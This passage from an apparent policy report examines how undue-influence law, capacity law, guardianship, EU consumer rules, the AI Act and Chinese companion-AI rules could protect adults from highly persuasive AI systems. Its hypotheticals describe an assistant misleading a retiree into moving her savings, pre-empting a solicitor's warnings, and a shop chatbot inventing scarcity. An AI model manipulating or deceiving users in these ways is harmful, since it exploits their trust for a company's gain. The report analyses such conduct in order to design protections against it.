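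Formal equality could also fail because there was no clear standard. UK Parliament's *Government of India Adjourned Debate* quotes the politician Thomas Macaulay, who in 1833 praised a "noble clause" against excluding Indians from office because of their colour. In 1852, Mill told the committee that no legal bar remained but that there was still "a practical exclusion". He said it would have to continue "until the natives are very much improved in character". An Indian clerk could not look up how much improvement was enough, or appeal to anyone outside the government that employed him.

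A test for adults facing AI persuaders could avoid some of these faults. Researchers could measure whether people accept a system's true claims more often than its false ones, and set the pass mark before the trial. Neither the company that built the system nor a government that wanted to suppress an argument should mark the results. The people a restriction would affect should be able to call their own witnesses. The restriction could lapse after two years unless a new trial supported it.

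The pass mark would still be open to abuse, because everyone would count as immature if it were set high enough. It should be no higher than the level the same people reach when they listen to other humans. Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that this level may not be very high.

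## Undue influence and adult guardianship in law

Even a fair test of maturity examines the listener. English courts have protected adults from other people's influence for more than two centuries without such a test. Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can undo a gift or contract that someone made because another person misused influence over them. The court does not have to find that the influenced person was incapable of running their own affairs. Guardianship does depend on such a finding, because it gives one person authority to decide for another who has been judged unable to decide.

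### Miss Allcard's gifts

The classic case on undue influence is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Allen's (2022) chapter of the same name recounts that Miss Allcard was 26 when her priest introduced her to an Anglican sisterhood called the Sisters of the Poor. She joined, took a vow of poverty, and accepted a rule of obedience to the sisterhood's superior, Miss Skinner. She could not seek outside advice without Miss Skinner's consent. Over the next few years she handed over almost everything she owned, in money and railway stock. She left in 1879 and sued for the return of her gifts in 1885.

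Nobody thought her incompetent. The Spectator reported in 1887 that the trial had shown her to be "unusually intelligent" and fully aware of what she had done. The trial judge found no undue influence, partly because she had intended the gifts and had taken advice from her brother, a barrister. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It considered both her free choice to join and her situation when she gave the stock, after years under the rule of obedience. Lord Justice Lindley saw no evidence that she was "unable to take care of herself", and the court found that Miss Skinner had not pressured her or kept anything for herself. But the court presumed that Miss Skinner had influenced the gifts, and Miss Skinner could not prove otherwise.

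Lindley said the law was there to save people from being victimised by others rather than from their own folly. Lord Justice Bowen described the rule as "a fetter placed upon the conscience of the recipient" and said it did not limit what the giver could do.

This is much closer to Mill's remarks about taking unfair advantage of people than to his exception for children. It also goes further than Mill did, because the court was willing to act without finding that Miss Skinner had deceived anyone or behaved badly. Lord Justice Cotton justified this on grounds of public policy, because relationships like this one are so easy to abuse that the stronger party should have to show she didn't do so.

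Miss Allcard still got nothing back. The court refused relief because she had waited six years after leaving before she sued.

### When a court presumes influence

In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restated the modern rules on undue influence. It heard eight appeals together, all involving wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts and later said their husbands had unduly influenced them. Mrs Etridge lost, but four of the other wives' appeals succeeded.

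Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, described two forms of undue influence. In the first, called actual undue influence, someone applies improper pressure, such as an unlawful threat. In the second, someone takes unfair advantage of a person who has come to trust or depend on them. This may leave no evidence of any particular act of persuasion, so the courts let the claimant rely on a presumption of undue influence. According to a summary of *Daniel v Drew*, a 2005 case, actual influence requires an act "to twist the mind of the donor", whereas presumed influence is more about failing to ensure that she had independent advice.

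A claim based on presumed influence usually goes like this:

1. The claimant shows that the other person had influence over her. In some relationships the court takes this for granted and will not hear evidence against it. They include parent and child, guardian and ward, solicitor and client, doctor and patient, and religious adviser and follower. In other relationships, including marriage, she has to prove that she placed her trust in the other person or was in their power.
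2. She shows that the transaction calls for an explanation, because ordinary motives such as friendship or charity do not readily account for it. Without this step, as Lord Nicholls pointed out, the law would treat a child's Christmas present to a parent as suspicious.
3. The other person must then produce evidence that she acted freely. The worse the deal was for her, the better that evidence has to be.
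4. If they can't, the court can set the transaction aside.

Unlike a finding of immaturity, a presumption of undue influence shifts the burden of proof to the stronger party, and only for one transaction. The claimant can still make other contracts.

Neither superior ability nor persuasion triggers the presumption. A bank understands loans far better than its customers do, but courts don't normally assume that it has this kind of influence over them. Lord Nicholls thought it only natural for a husband to exaggerate somewhat about the future of his business. The problem arises when his wife relies on him to look after her interests and he puts his own first.

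On this approach, a sales chatbot that someone uses once on a shop's website is probably no different from a salesman, however clever it is. The doctrine is much more likely to cover an assistant that someone has consulted about money every week for a year. Lord Nicholls deliberately left the list of relationships open, and courts had already applied similar reasoning to a junior employee, Miss Burch, who guaranteed her employer's debts without limit and put up her flat as security. A court would still have to decide whose influence the assistant exercises, and the obvious answer is the company that runs it, at least when the company profits from the advice.

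The doctrine can also go too far. Allen describes a 2002 Australian case in which a Hare Krishna follower read scriptures about giving and then gave her family home, worth $87,000, to the founders of a Hare Krishna community. They had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching. Nobody had exploited her, but the judge still found undue influence. Allen thinks courts in such cases pay too little attention to the beliefs people chose and the reasons those beliefs gave them to donate. A similar ruling about AI could undo a charitable gift someone made after months of honest conversation with an assistant, even if the assistant had advised against it.

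### Advice in place of a test

The wives in *Etridge* were trying to escape contracts with banks that had not influenced anybody. The House of Lords had to decide what a bank should do when a husband might have unduly influenced his wife. It held that a bank must take certain steps whenever one partner guarantees the other's debts. The bank does not have to inquire into the couple's marriage first.

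The bank writes to the wife directly and asks her to choose a solicitor. It sends the solicitor details of her husband's debts and the new loan. The solicitor meets her without her husband and explains in plain language how much she could owe, that she could lose her home or go bankrupt, and that she is free to refuse. If she wants to go ahead, the solicitor confirms to the bank in writing that she has had this advice. A bank that skips these steps may lose its security if the husband did unduly influence her.

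The solicitor can advise her against the loan but cannot veto it, except in the rare case where someone is obviously and seriously wronging her. Lord Nicholls quoted an earlier judge's view that it is "for adult persons of competent mind to decide" what they will do, and that independent advice does not mean independent approval.

He also rejected the suggestion that solicitors should question each wife to establish whether her husband had influenced her. He thought that many wives would be outraged, and that the exercise would be expensive and would rarely settle the matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 out of 1,000 wives are acting under undue influence, and that a questionnaire detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 16 women correctly and 98 wrongly, so about six in seven of the women it flagged would have been making their own choice. Offering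 all 1,000 women an explanation would avoid this problem without insulting them or taking anything away from them. Testing every adult for vulnerability to AI persuasion would also produce mostly false positives, unless the test were very accurate or a large share of adults were vulnerable.

The UK Supreme Court extended the banks' duty in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025). A couple had jointly borrowed £384,000, and the bank knew that £39,500 of this, about a tenth, was meant to pay off the man's car loan and credit card. The trial judge found that he had unduly influenced his partner, but three courts in turn held that the bank could treat the loan as an ordinary joint one. The Court of Appeal reached this result by considering the loan as a whole. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed its decision, holding that a bank must follow the *Etridge* steps whenever more than a trivial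 part of a joint loan pays off one partner's own debts.

The judges wanted a rule that a bank could apply just by reading the application. A rule for AI could work the same way. For example, a bank could offer independent advice whenever a customer wanted to make a large payment to the company behind her AI assistant, or to a business that paid that company commission. The bank would not have to judge how persuasive the assistant was.

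Advice doesn't always work, though. Lawyers for the wives in *Etridge* called the existing system a charade, and Lord Nicholls agreed that the quality of some of the advice was disturbing. In an older case, *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar*, a solicitor made sure that a woman understood a deed of gift and was signing it freely. The court still set the gift aside, because he hadn't asked enough questions to learn that she was giving away nearly all her property, or told her that she could achieve the same thing through a will.

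Even excellent advice may leave the influence intact, since a person can understand exactly what she is doing and still do it because somebody else has taken over her judgement. The courts therefore set two standards. Anyone who had influence over her has to show that she was free of it, and according to *Niersmans v Pesticcio*, a solicitor's advice helps to show this only if it was "effective to free the donor". The bank normally has to show only that a solicitor confirmed that she had received the advice. Lord Nicholls acknowledged that this is a compromise. The only way to protect every wife would have been to ban such guarantees, which would also have stopped couples from using their homes to raise money for a business.

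### What the Mental Capacity Act tests

England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which also applies in Wales, starts from the person's own abilities. To make a decision, a person has to be able to do four things:

- understand the relevant information, including the likely consequences of choosing one way or the other;
- retain it, if only for a short time;
- use or weigh it in reaching a decision;
- communicate the decision by any means.

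Everyone must assume that a person has capacity until someone shows, on the balance of probabilities, that the person lacks it. Before concluding that a person can't decide, others must take all practicable steps to help them do so, for example by explaining things in simpler words or with pictures. An unwise decision doesn't prove incapacity. The inability must result from "an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain", which may be temporary. Others may decide for the person only when these conditions are met, and they must act in the person's best interests and with as little restriction as possible.

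Under the Act, competence is a threshold applied to one decision at a time, so Wikler's enhanced majority could not use the Act against its neighbours merely because it was cleverer.

Suppose a retired teacher has talked to an AI assistant about money for a year. Over six weeks it convinces her, wrongly, that the banks are about to fail, and she decides to move her £80,000 savings into an investment scheme. She can explain how the scheme works, and she remembers the details from one week to the next. She can list the risks, compare them with the risks of leaving the money where it is, and tell the bank clerk clearly what she wants. She seems to meet all four criteria, although her main reason for moving the money is false.

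One might object that she doesn't really understand her situation if she believes something false about it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity* describes a 2023 case in which a judge accepted an argument of this kind. Sudiksha Thirumalesh was 19, fully conscious, and dying of a rare genetic disorder. Her doctors wanted to move her to palliative care, but she did not believe she would die soon and hoped to try an experimental treatment in North America. She said she wanted to "die trying to live". Two psychiatrists concluded that she had capacity. Five weeks before she died, the judge disagreed, finding that she could not use or weigh information she refused to believe.

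The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in 2024. Lady Justice King held that the judge had followed a mistaken earlier decision, and that the Act does not require belief. A patient's rejection of what her doctors agree on may be a sign that she can't understand or weigh it, but does not prove that she can't. One of the psychiatrists had accepted that Sudiksha's beliefs were false but did not think they were delusions, because they had an understandable basis in her family's beliefs.

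The teacher's belief has an understandable basis too. Her assistant showed her figures, answered her questions, and had been right about her tax return. After this decision, nobody could declare her incapable just because she believed the assistant rather than her bank.

A harder case would be someone who can recite every warning but can no longer give any of them weight, whatever the evidence. She might fail the third part of the test, but the Act would apply only if this resulted from an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. A lawyer could argue that a sufficiently powerful persuader disturbs the functioning of the mind. But nearly every persuader changes how someone thinks, so without some further limit the argument would also cover effective advertising.

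Professionals may also be tempted to say that a person who disagrees with them lacks insight. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures* (2025) discusses *CT v London Borough of Lambeth*, which it calls in many ways a companion to Sudiksha's case. The same danger existed in British India, where resistance could count against people.

### Capable adults under someone's control

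The Act therefore leaves out adults whose minds are sound but whose choices someone else controls. 39 Essex Chambers' *DL v A Local Authority & Others* (2012) summarises a 2012 Court of Appeal case that dealt with this gap. The local authority alleged that a man who lived with his elderly parents was aggressive towards them and controlled who could visit. It also alleged that he was pressing his father to sign over the house and pressing both parents to let his mother move into a care home against her wishes. The court assumed that both parents had capacity, and the son argued that the courts therefore had no right to intervene.

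The judges held that they did, because the Act had not abolished the High Court's older power to protect adults who were under constraint, coercion or undue influence. The order in this case restrained the son and left his parents free to do what they liked. Lord Justice McFarlane approved of using the power in a "facilitative, rather than dictatorial" way, to give people back their ability to decide, but he refused to limit it to temporary orders. Lord Justice Davis warned that adults are entitled to be eccentric, obstinate and irrational, and that the state needs much more than an unwise decision before it steps in.

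This power is probably the nearest thing in English law to Mill's official at the bridge. A court could use it to keep a persuader away for a while so that the person can think. If the teacher's family learned what was happening, for example, a judge might order the company to stop the assistant discussing the scheme with her for a month. But lawyers still disagree about when the power applies and what a judge may order, and the Court of Appeal chose not to define the vulnerable adults it covers. If very effective persuasion were enough to bring someone under the power, judges could supervise almost anyone.

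### Guardianship and Article 12

Some adults fail the capacity test, and most legal systems let someone else decide for them. In *Incapacity*, a chapter of a contract law textbook, McKendrick describes the conflict this creates for older people: the law should not infantilise them by taking away their power to make contracts, but it should not leave them open to exploitation either.

Guardianship settles the conflict by taking away some or all of that power. This can stop a swindler, but it also stops the person from making ordinary decisions and learning from the results. Limited guardianship reduces the loss by covering only certain matters. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* supports that approach. It recommends that parents, professionals and legal advocates share the authority, and rejects the idea that special formal advocates represent people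 best. Sharing authority helps against a strong persuader, which would have to win over several people instead of one.

Disability campaigners have made a more radical criticism. Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, and countries must give them access to the support they need to use it. In *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interpreted this as ruling out what it calls substitute decision-making. This includes any legal system that removes a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision, or that allows someone else to appoint a decision-maker against the person's will. The definition covers limited guardianship and, it seems, the Mental Capacity Act. The committee said that an impairment "must never be grounds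 for denying legal capacity". It wants countries to replace all such systems with supported decision-making, in which people get help to understand and decide but keep the final say.

Several governments read the convention differently. When Australia and Canada joined it, both declared that they understood Article 12 to permit substitute decisions in some circumstances. The obvious argument for their position is that a person in a coma can't make a decision even with support, so someone else has to make it. The committee answers that others should then follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not their own view of the person's best interests. The two standards may often lead to the same decision, because the Mental Capacity Act already requires decision-makers to consider a person's past wishes, beliefs and values. They differ most when someone can say what they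 want, but the choice looks disastrous and seems to result from not understanding it.

Reform has been slow by the committee's standard. The committee was concerned that many people in Finland were still under guardianship despite reforms to the country's guardianship law, according to observations collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025). In 2023 it had complained that Germany's 2021 reform did not eliminate all substitute decisions, according to another of the Alliance's collections. In Azerbaijan, courts made at least 828 guardianship decisions in 2023, and a further Alliance document shows that the committee objected to a scheme there called patronage, which was supposed to provide support but which the committee thought was substitute decision-making under another name.

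Figures like these measure how often courts take decisions away from people, but not whether people decide better with support. A useful trial for the question about AI would have people discuss a choice with the same persuasive system and randomly assign half of them a human supporter. Researchers could then compare how many true and false claims each group accepted, and how many people in each group stood by their choice six months later.

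On the committee's view, the teacher would keep legal capacity, because even a serious impairment can't justify removing it and the teacher has none. But whoever provides the support is well placed to influence the person, and Article 12 requires safeguards against undue influence and conflicts of interest. Guarding against these is difficult in a case like Sudiksha's, because her family were the natural people to support her and they shared the belief that her doctors considered false.

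An AI assistant would also make a good supporter in many ways. It can explain a pension document in simple language, at any hour and without impatience. Both the Act and the committee call for this kind of help. Anyone who came to rely on an assistant for it would be placing in the assistant the kind of trust that undue influence law was developed to protect.

### A competent adult and a stronger persuader

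Undue influence is a much better model than guardianship for the teacher. She trusted the assistant with her finances, and moving all her savings into an obscure scheme calls for an explanation. If the company behind the assistant earned a commission on the sale, a court could require the company to show that she acted freely, and to pay her back if it couldn't. Nobody would have to assess her mental capacity, and she would still decide what to do with the £80,000 afterwards. Guardianship would give that decision to someone else because of a weakness that might appear only when she talks to one system.

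Independent advice is the weakest part of the model. A solicitor advising a wife under the *Etridge* rules mostly has to tell her what her husband may have left out, such as the size of his overdraft, and does not have to out-argue him. A capable AI system need not leave anything out. It could tell the teacher in advance what a solicitor would say against the scheme and give her a reply to each warning. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, an unrestricted system made dozens of factual claims in one short conversation. No solicitor could check six weeks of such claims in an hour's meeting. Coached champion debaters, who are better at persuasion than most solicitors, still moved listeners less than the AI did.

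An adviser has some advantages that the debaters lacked. The persuader would not be in the room, and the company might have to hand over a record of the conversations. The most important advice may be simple, for instance that the teacher will have nothing to live on if the scheme fails. An adviser could use another AI system to check the claims, but the teacher would then depend on that system's honesty too.

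Delay might help more than argument. In the same trials, most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded some months later. Nobody can hold up a payment for that long, and the trials did not measure how much had faded after a few weeks. But a month's pause before a very large transfer would at least give her time to talk to other people, though it would help much less if she kept talking to the assistant every evening.

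A remedy after the event also requires someone to ask for it. Miss Allcard did so only after she had left the sisterhood and changed her religion, and by then it was too late. The teacher may never sue if she goes on believing what the assistant told her, and the more persuasive the assistant is, the less likely she is to complain. This is a reason to impose duties on banks and AI companies in advance, as the House of Lords did with lenders.

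The doctrine is also mainly about property. Much of what people fear from AI persuaders involves no gift or contract, and the persuader may gain nothing that a court could order it to return. A judge could order the teacher's savings returned, but could not undo a vote she had cast because of what the assistant told her.

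## European and Chinese rules on vulnerable users

Courts usually step in after someone has been persuaded, but regulators can tell companies in advance what they may do. To write such rules, regulators have to decide how capable an ordinary adult is. European consumer law has long assumed that ordinary adults are fairly capable, and lawyers now disagree about whether that assumption still makes sense when sellers use data and AI.

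### The average consumer

The EU's main law on sales tactics, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, judges a tactic by its likely effect on an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The EU's Court of Justice had used this standard in 1998, in a case about eggs sold as "six-grain" although the six grains made up only 60% of the hens' feed. Judges can apply it without a survey by deciding for themselves how such a consumer would typically react, so the standard partly sets how careful buyers ought to be. A seller is not at fault if only an unusually careless person would misunderstand a label.

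The directive makes an exception for groups particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If a tactic is likely to distort only such a group's choices, and the seller could have foreseen this, a court judges the tactic by its effect on an average member of that group. For example, a seller of toy swords may have to drop the claim that a plastic sword gives its owner a dragon's strength, because a five-year-old might believe it, even though hardly any adult would.

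Being vulnerable in this sense is very different from being immature in Mill's, because the law restricts only what sellers may do to credulous people, who remain free to buy what they like.

### The argument that everyone is vulnerable

In *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2021), Helberger, Sax, Strycharz and Micklitz argue that the division between average and vulnerable consumers fails in digital markets because everyone there is vulnerable. An online seller designs the setting in which people choose, collects data on their behaviour, and keeps adjusting the design to whatever works. Vulnerability then comes from the relationship between buyer and seller and has little to do with the buyer's abilities, much as the move from farm to city made Wikler's farm residents seem dull.

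Vulnerability also varies over time. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists financial pressure, exhaustion, emotional distress and loneliness among the things that can change how someone responds to a seller. Everyone experiences some of these occasionally, and a seller with enough data can detect when a person is experiencing them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a woman is too tired or upset to judge an offer well on one evening in twenty. A shop that sends her 100 messages on random evenings will reach her in that state about five times. A shop that can tell from her browsing when she is low might reach her in that state with 35 of its 100 messages. The second shop can do this without making her less capable or its messages more persuasive.

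Two of the four researchers made a similar case to lawmakers in May 2026. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) trace manipulative design to business models that depend on keeping people engaged and to "structural asymmetries of power and information" between companies and consumers.

If the seller's data and design create the buyer's weakness, the obvious remedy is to restrict the data and the design. That leaves decisions with the buyer, so it does not require treating all adults as children when they deal with a machine.

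If everyone counts as vulnerable, the category no longer identifies who needs extra protection. A judge who has found both a woman with early dementia and her healthy neighbour vulnerable still has to explain why the woman needs more protection. The label could also encourage officials who want to supervise adults more closely, even though Helberger and her colleagues give them no good reason to do so.

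A reply in *Common Market Law Review* (2025) proposes keeping the average-consumer standard but expecting less of that consumer, who would presumably skim the terms, accept the default settings and tend to believe a confident assistant. The Court of Justice moved in this direction in 2024, in a case about a lender called Compass Banca, when it held that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair even a reasonably observant consumer's decisions.

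The modest reading seems better for most purposes. It lets a court act against a tactic that would fool ordinary people without finding anything wrong with them, and it keeps a separate category for those who need more help. But it works less well for the woman whom the shop targets on her bad evenings. However modestly a judge describes the average consumer, that consumer is in an average state of mind, and the shop has chosen moments when she is not. Helberger and her colleagues better explain why that is unfair.

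### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the 2005 directive. The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) mentions "new and more sophisticated ways of influencing consumers' choices" and says vulnerable consumers are particularly affected. Despite its title, it would cover sales tactics in physical shops as well as online.

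The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to negotiate the text and may change it. The rules would apply twelve months after the final version enters into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) discusses a timetable under which they should be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

The Commission's most general rule, Article 10, would protect consumers without declaring them all vulnerable. It would prohibit traders from running online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that a similar ban in the EU's Digital Services Act covers only online platforms, while this one would cover every trader with an online interface.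 An annex lists ten designs that would be unlawful in all circumstances, such as fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The Commission could add to the list without a new law.

Someone who complained about a listed design would not have to show that she was a vulnerable consumer or an average one. Article 10 therefore provides much of the protection that Helberger and her colleagues want without adopting their description of consumers.

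It is less certain how Article 10 would apply to a persuasive chatbot. If a shop's chatbot told a customer that twelve other people were looking at the same jacket when nobody was, the ban would almost certainly cover it. The ban would be harder to apply if the chatbot persuaded her with thirty accurate facts about the jacket in ten minutes. Under the 2005 directive, distorting someone's behaviour means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and accurate facts normally improve that ability. A lawyer would have to argue that thirty facts were too many to think about in that time. The trials by Hackenburg and colleagues give that argument some support, but no court has considered it under the new wording.

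Article 5(3) keeps vulnerability as a special case but rewords the test. The new wording refers to "disability, age, credulity, or any specific misfortune or circumstance", and the circumstance must be serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A healthy man of forty whose wife died last week could qualify. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the change as recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances as well as from categories like age.

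Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, complains that "being vulnerable is no longer enough". The requirement of gravity does seem demanding. A bereavement probably meets it, but an ordinary bad evening probably doesn't, and that is the kind of moment a seller with good data can exploit most often.

The new test resembles Mill's exception for people in a passing state that prevents reflection. Mill used the exception to justify stopping such a person from crossing a bridge, whereas Article 5(3) restricts whoever is trying to persuade them. The wording seems to assume that the misfortune exists before the seller takes advantage of it. A consumer who had merely talked to a very persuasive system would have trouble meeting the test, so the Act doesn't treat adults as vulnerable simply because an AI outmatches them.

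### Off switches and defaults

The proposal leaves adults more choice about features that keep them online. Article 17 covers autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for using an app every day and some kinds of AI interaction. Companies could leave these features on by default but would have to let people turn them off. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered having them off by default for everyone but decided against it, partly because of the effect on business models and consumers' experience. Among people who answered its consultation and supported EU action, 58% preferred having to opt in. People who answer consultations are rarely typical, so this is weak evidence of what most users want.

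She objects that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves from something companies have designed and tested to hold their attention. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, which annoyed people so much that the annoyance became an argument for weakening privacy law.

She seems to be right about defaults, and Mill's principle gives no reason to disagree, because any adult who wants a feature that starts switched off can still turn it on. The switch is also least useful to someone at one in the morning who has been scrolling for three hours. That person would do better to set it earlier in the day, but would have to think of it then.

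Treating someone as immature would involve requiring another person's approval for some of their choices. Under Article 14, for example, games aimed at minors would have to keep virtual currencies switched off until a parent approved, whereas an adult facing the same default could change it herself.

The free-trial rule that Busch describes would also protect adults without deciding for them. A free trial would turn into a paid subscription only if the customer expressly agreed when the trial ended. The customer would decide after using the product, when the sales pitch is no longer fresh. Busch regrets that a company could avoid the rule by charging one euro for the trial.

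### AI agents that buy on someone's behalf

The proposal also deals with AI systems that make purchases themselves. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, explains Article 26, which applies to companies that offer consumers software able to conclude contracts for them. Before the software buys anything, the consumer has to choose one of three settings:

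- she confirms every contract;
- she confirms only some, for instance those above a price she has set;
- she confirms none and lets the agent decide.

The consumer can change the setting at any time, and she keeps her consumer rights even if she lets the agent do everything. This is very different from guardianship, because she delegates her own authority and can take it back.

Under Article 26, if the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get her confirmation, even if she chose never to confirm anything. William Fry's lawyers describe this as a duty of loyalty. An agent funded by commissions would have to ask her about each sponsored purchase, while one funded by subscriptions could buy groceries unattended.

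Like the rule for banks in *Etridge*, this duty depends on a financial fact that an inspector can check. The extra confirmation is mildly paternalistic, because a fully informed adult might prefer to skip it, though it takes her only one click.

A confirmation click may not protect consumers much, though. Warnings and labels made little difference in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, although people might look more closely at a conflict of interest when buying a car. But after an agent has spent ten minutes explaining why a product is ideal, the consumer will usually confirm the purchase. The rule is better at preventing purchases she would otherwise not have noticed than those she has been talked into.

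Article 26 also excludes financial services. It would not protect the retired teacher whose assistant talked her into moving £80,000, even if she lived in Dublin and the Act were already in force. Other financial rules might still protect her, but a duty to disclose commissions would matter most for a large investment.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Two separate rules in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act (2024) have prohibited certain kinds of manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025. Companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

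The first protects everyone, whatever their age or abilities. It has four conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which people do not consciously notice, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
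4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The second rule covers systems that exploit a weakness due to someone's age, disability or particular social or economic situation, such as severe poverty. Like the first, it applies only if the system distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, but it does not require a manipulative technique or an impaired ability to decide. A sales method that would be lawful with most adults could therefore be unlawful if a system aimed it at people in desperate debt.

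Both rules stop companies from supplying or using certain systems, but neither reduces anyone's authority over their own life. The first, like the law of undue influence, protects adults without anyone having to find them incompetent.

Article 5's conditions also exclude many cases. Being persuaded to choose one free novel over another is not a significant harm, so the chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment would probably have been lawful under Article 5 even when it concealed its purpose. If the teacher lost her savings, she could show significant harm, but she would still have to show that the assistant used a deceptive technique, which is doubtful if it gave her false figures by mistake. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that most chatbots face minimal obligations under the Act unless they engage in explicitly manipulative practices.

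A system that persuades calmly, with accurate claims and no hidden aim, falls outside both rules. This is probably deliberate, since a ban on effective persuasion would also cover a chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory. But a system could therefore be a superhuman persuader by this report's definition and still comply with Article 5.

The AI Act reaches beyond commerce, whereas the Digital Fairness Act would apply only to dealings between traders and consumers and so would not cover a political party's chatbot. A deceptive political chatbot could break the AI Act's first rule, but someone would have to establish that a changed vote was a significant harm. Most people would agree that it was if the chatbot had deceived voters about where to vote, but they would agree much less readily if the deception had been about taxes.

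### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules cover AI systems that imitate human personality and ways of talking in continuous emotional interaction with users, such as a chatbot that acts as a friend. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published the measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Regulators and commentators were worried about emotional dependence as well as false beliefs, and people were especially concerned about minors and older adults, according to IAPP's *China's new AI rules*.

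The final measures limit what these systems may produce for minors. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) lists content that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotional reactions or promote harmful habits. The measures also cover users in general. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China and four co-issuing authorities adopted Interim Measures* records a provision on user rights in Article 16.

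An earlier draft shows in more detail how the regulators thought about each group, though drafts and final rules can differ. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, the draft would have required a special mode for minors, with time limits and filtered content, and a guardian's consent before a minor could use a companionship service. Users could also have chosen settings such as time limits and periodic reminders of reality, and companies would have needed permission to use what people told their chatbots. The permission rule fits Helberger and her colleagues' argument well because it limits the data that makes people easy to influence.

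The draft's provisions on older people come closest of these rules to treating adults as children. Providers would have had to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, which is a mild requirement because the user picks the person and can presumably decline. But Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that the draft also banned services that simulate family relationships for older users.

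A widow of 75 might enjoy talking to a voice on her tablet as if it were her son, knowing that it is software and that her son lives abroad. The ban would formally restrict only the provider, but it would take away something she had chosen with full knowledge, because of her age. This is hard paternalism of the kind Dworkin calls impure. The best defence of the ban is that such services make it easy to defraud lonely people, and that many who start out knowing the voice is software may come to depend on it. That would justify requiring reminders or banning purchases during the conversation, but it does not obviously justify a ban for everyone above some age, when a lonely woman of 45 could use the same service.

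The draft raises a different concern for all adults because it would have required training data to fit "socialist core values and traditional Chinese culture". A government that restrains other persuaders can also decide what the remaining ones are trained to say. Adults in such a system might be safer from salesmen but less likely to encounter arguments against the government. Mill would object to this control over what people hear even if every listener were immature.

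### Age lines on the internet

Most of these rules regulate the persuader. The ones that limit the protected person's own choices do so based on age.

| Rule | Status | Who it protects | Whose choices it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed | Everyone | The trader's |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 5(3) | Proposed | People whose judgement is impaired | The trader's |
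| Digital Fairness Act, Article 14 | Proposed | Minors who play games | The trader's and the minor's |
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Everyone, with a second rule for certain weaknesses | The AI company's or user's |
| China, companions for minors | Draft | Minors | The provider's and the minor's |
| China, simulated relatives | Draft | Older people | The provider's and the older person's |

A fixed age is harder to apply online, because websites have no direct proof of a user's age. The Digital Fairness Act would ban advertising based on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data, when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that traders would not have to collect extra data to find out, which narrows the ban. The proposal leaves age checks to another proposal, the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission put forward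 in September 2026.

Geopolitechs explains that Chinese law counts everyone under 18 as a minor and separately requires a guardian's consent to process personal information about children under 14. Companies have to know whether a user is under 14, between 14 and 17, or an adult, and Geopolitechs expects compliance to be extremely difficult.

Checking ages online also affects adults. To identify children, a service generally has to ask all its users for proof of age or estimate their ages, so an adult may have to prove she is an adult before talking to a chatbot. This is a small imposition if the system confirms only that she is over 18 and keeps no record, but it still briefly reverses the usual burden of proof.

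Protecting people by vulnerability instead of age creates a worse problem. Article 13 of the Digital Fairness Act would forbid harmful personalised prices when the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is vulnerable. If traders had to find out, each would need to know who was bereaved, in debt or easily led, which is the same information a dishonest trader would want. The Commission chose not to require this, so a trader can avoid the duty by not looking. A ban that covers everyone, like Article 10, avoids this dilemma because the company doesn't need to know anything about the person it is talking to.

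## Evidence kept from jurors: the case for epistemic paternalism

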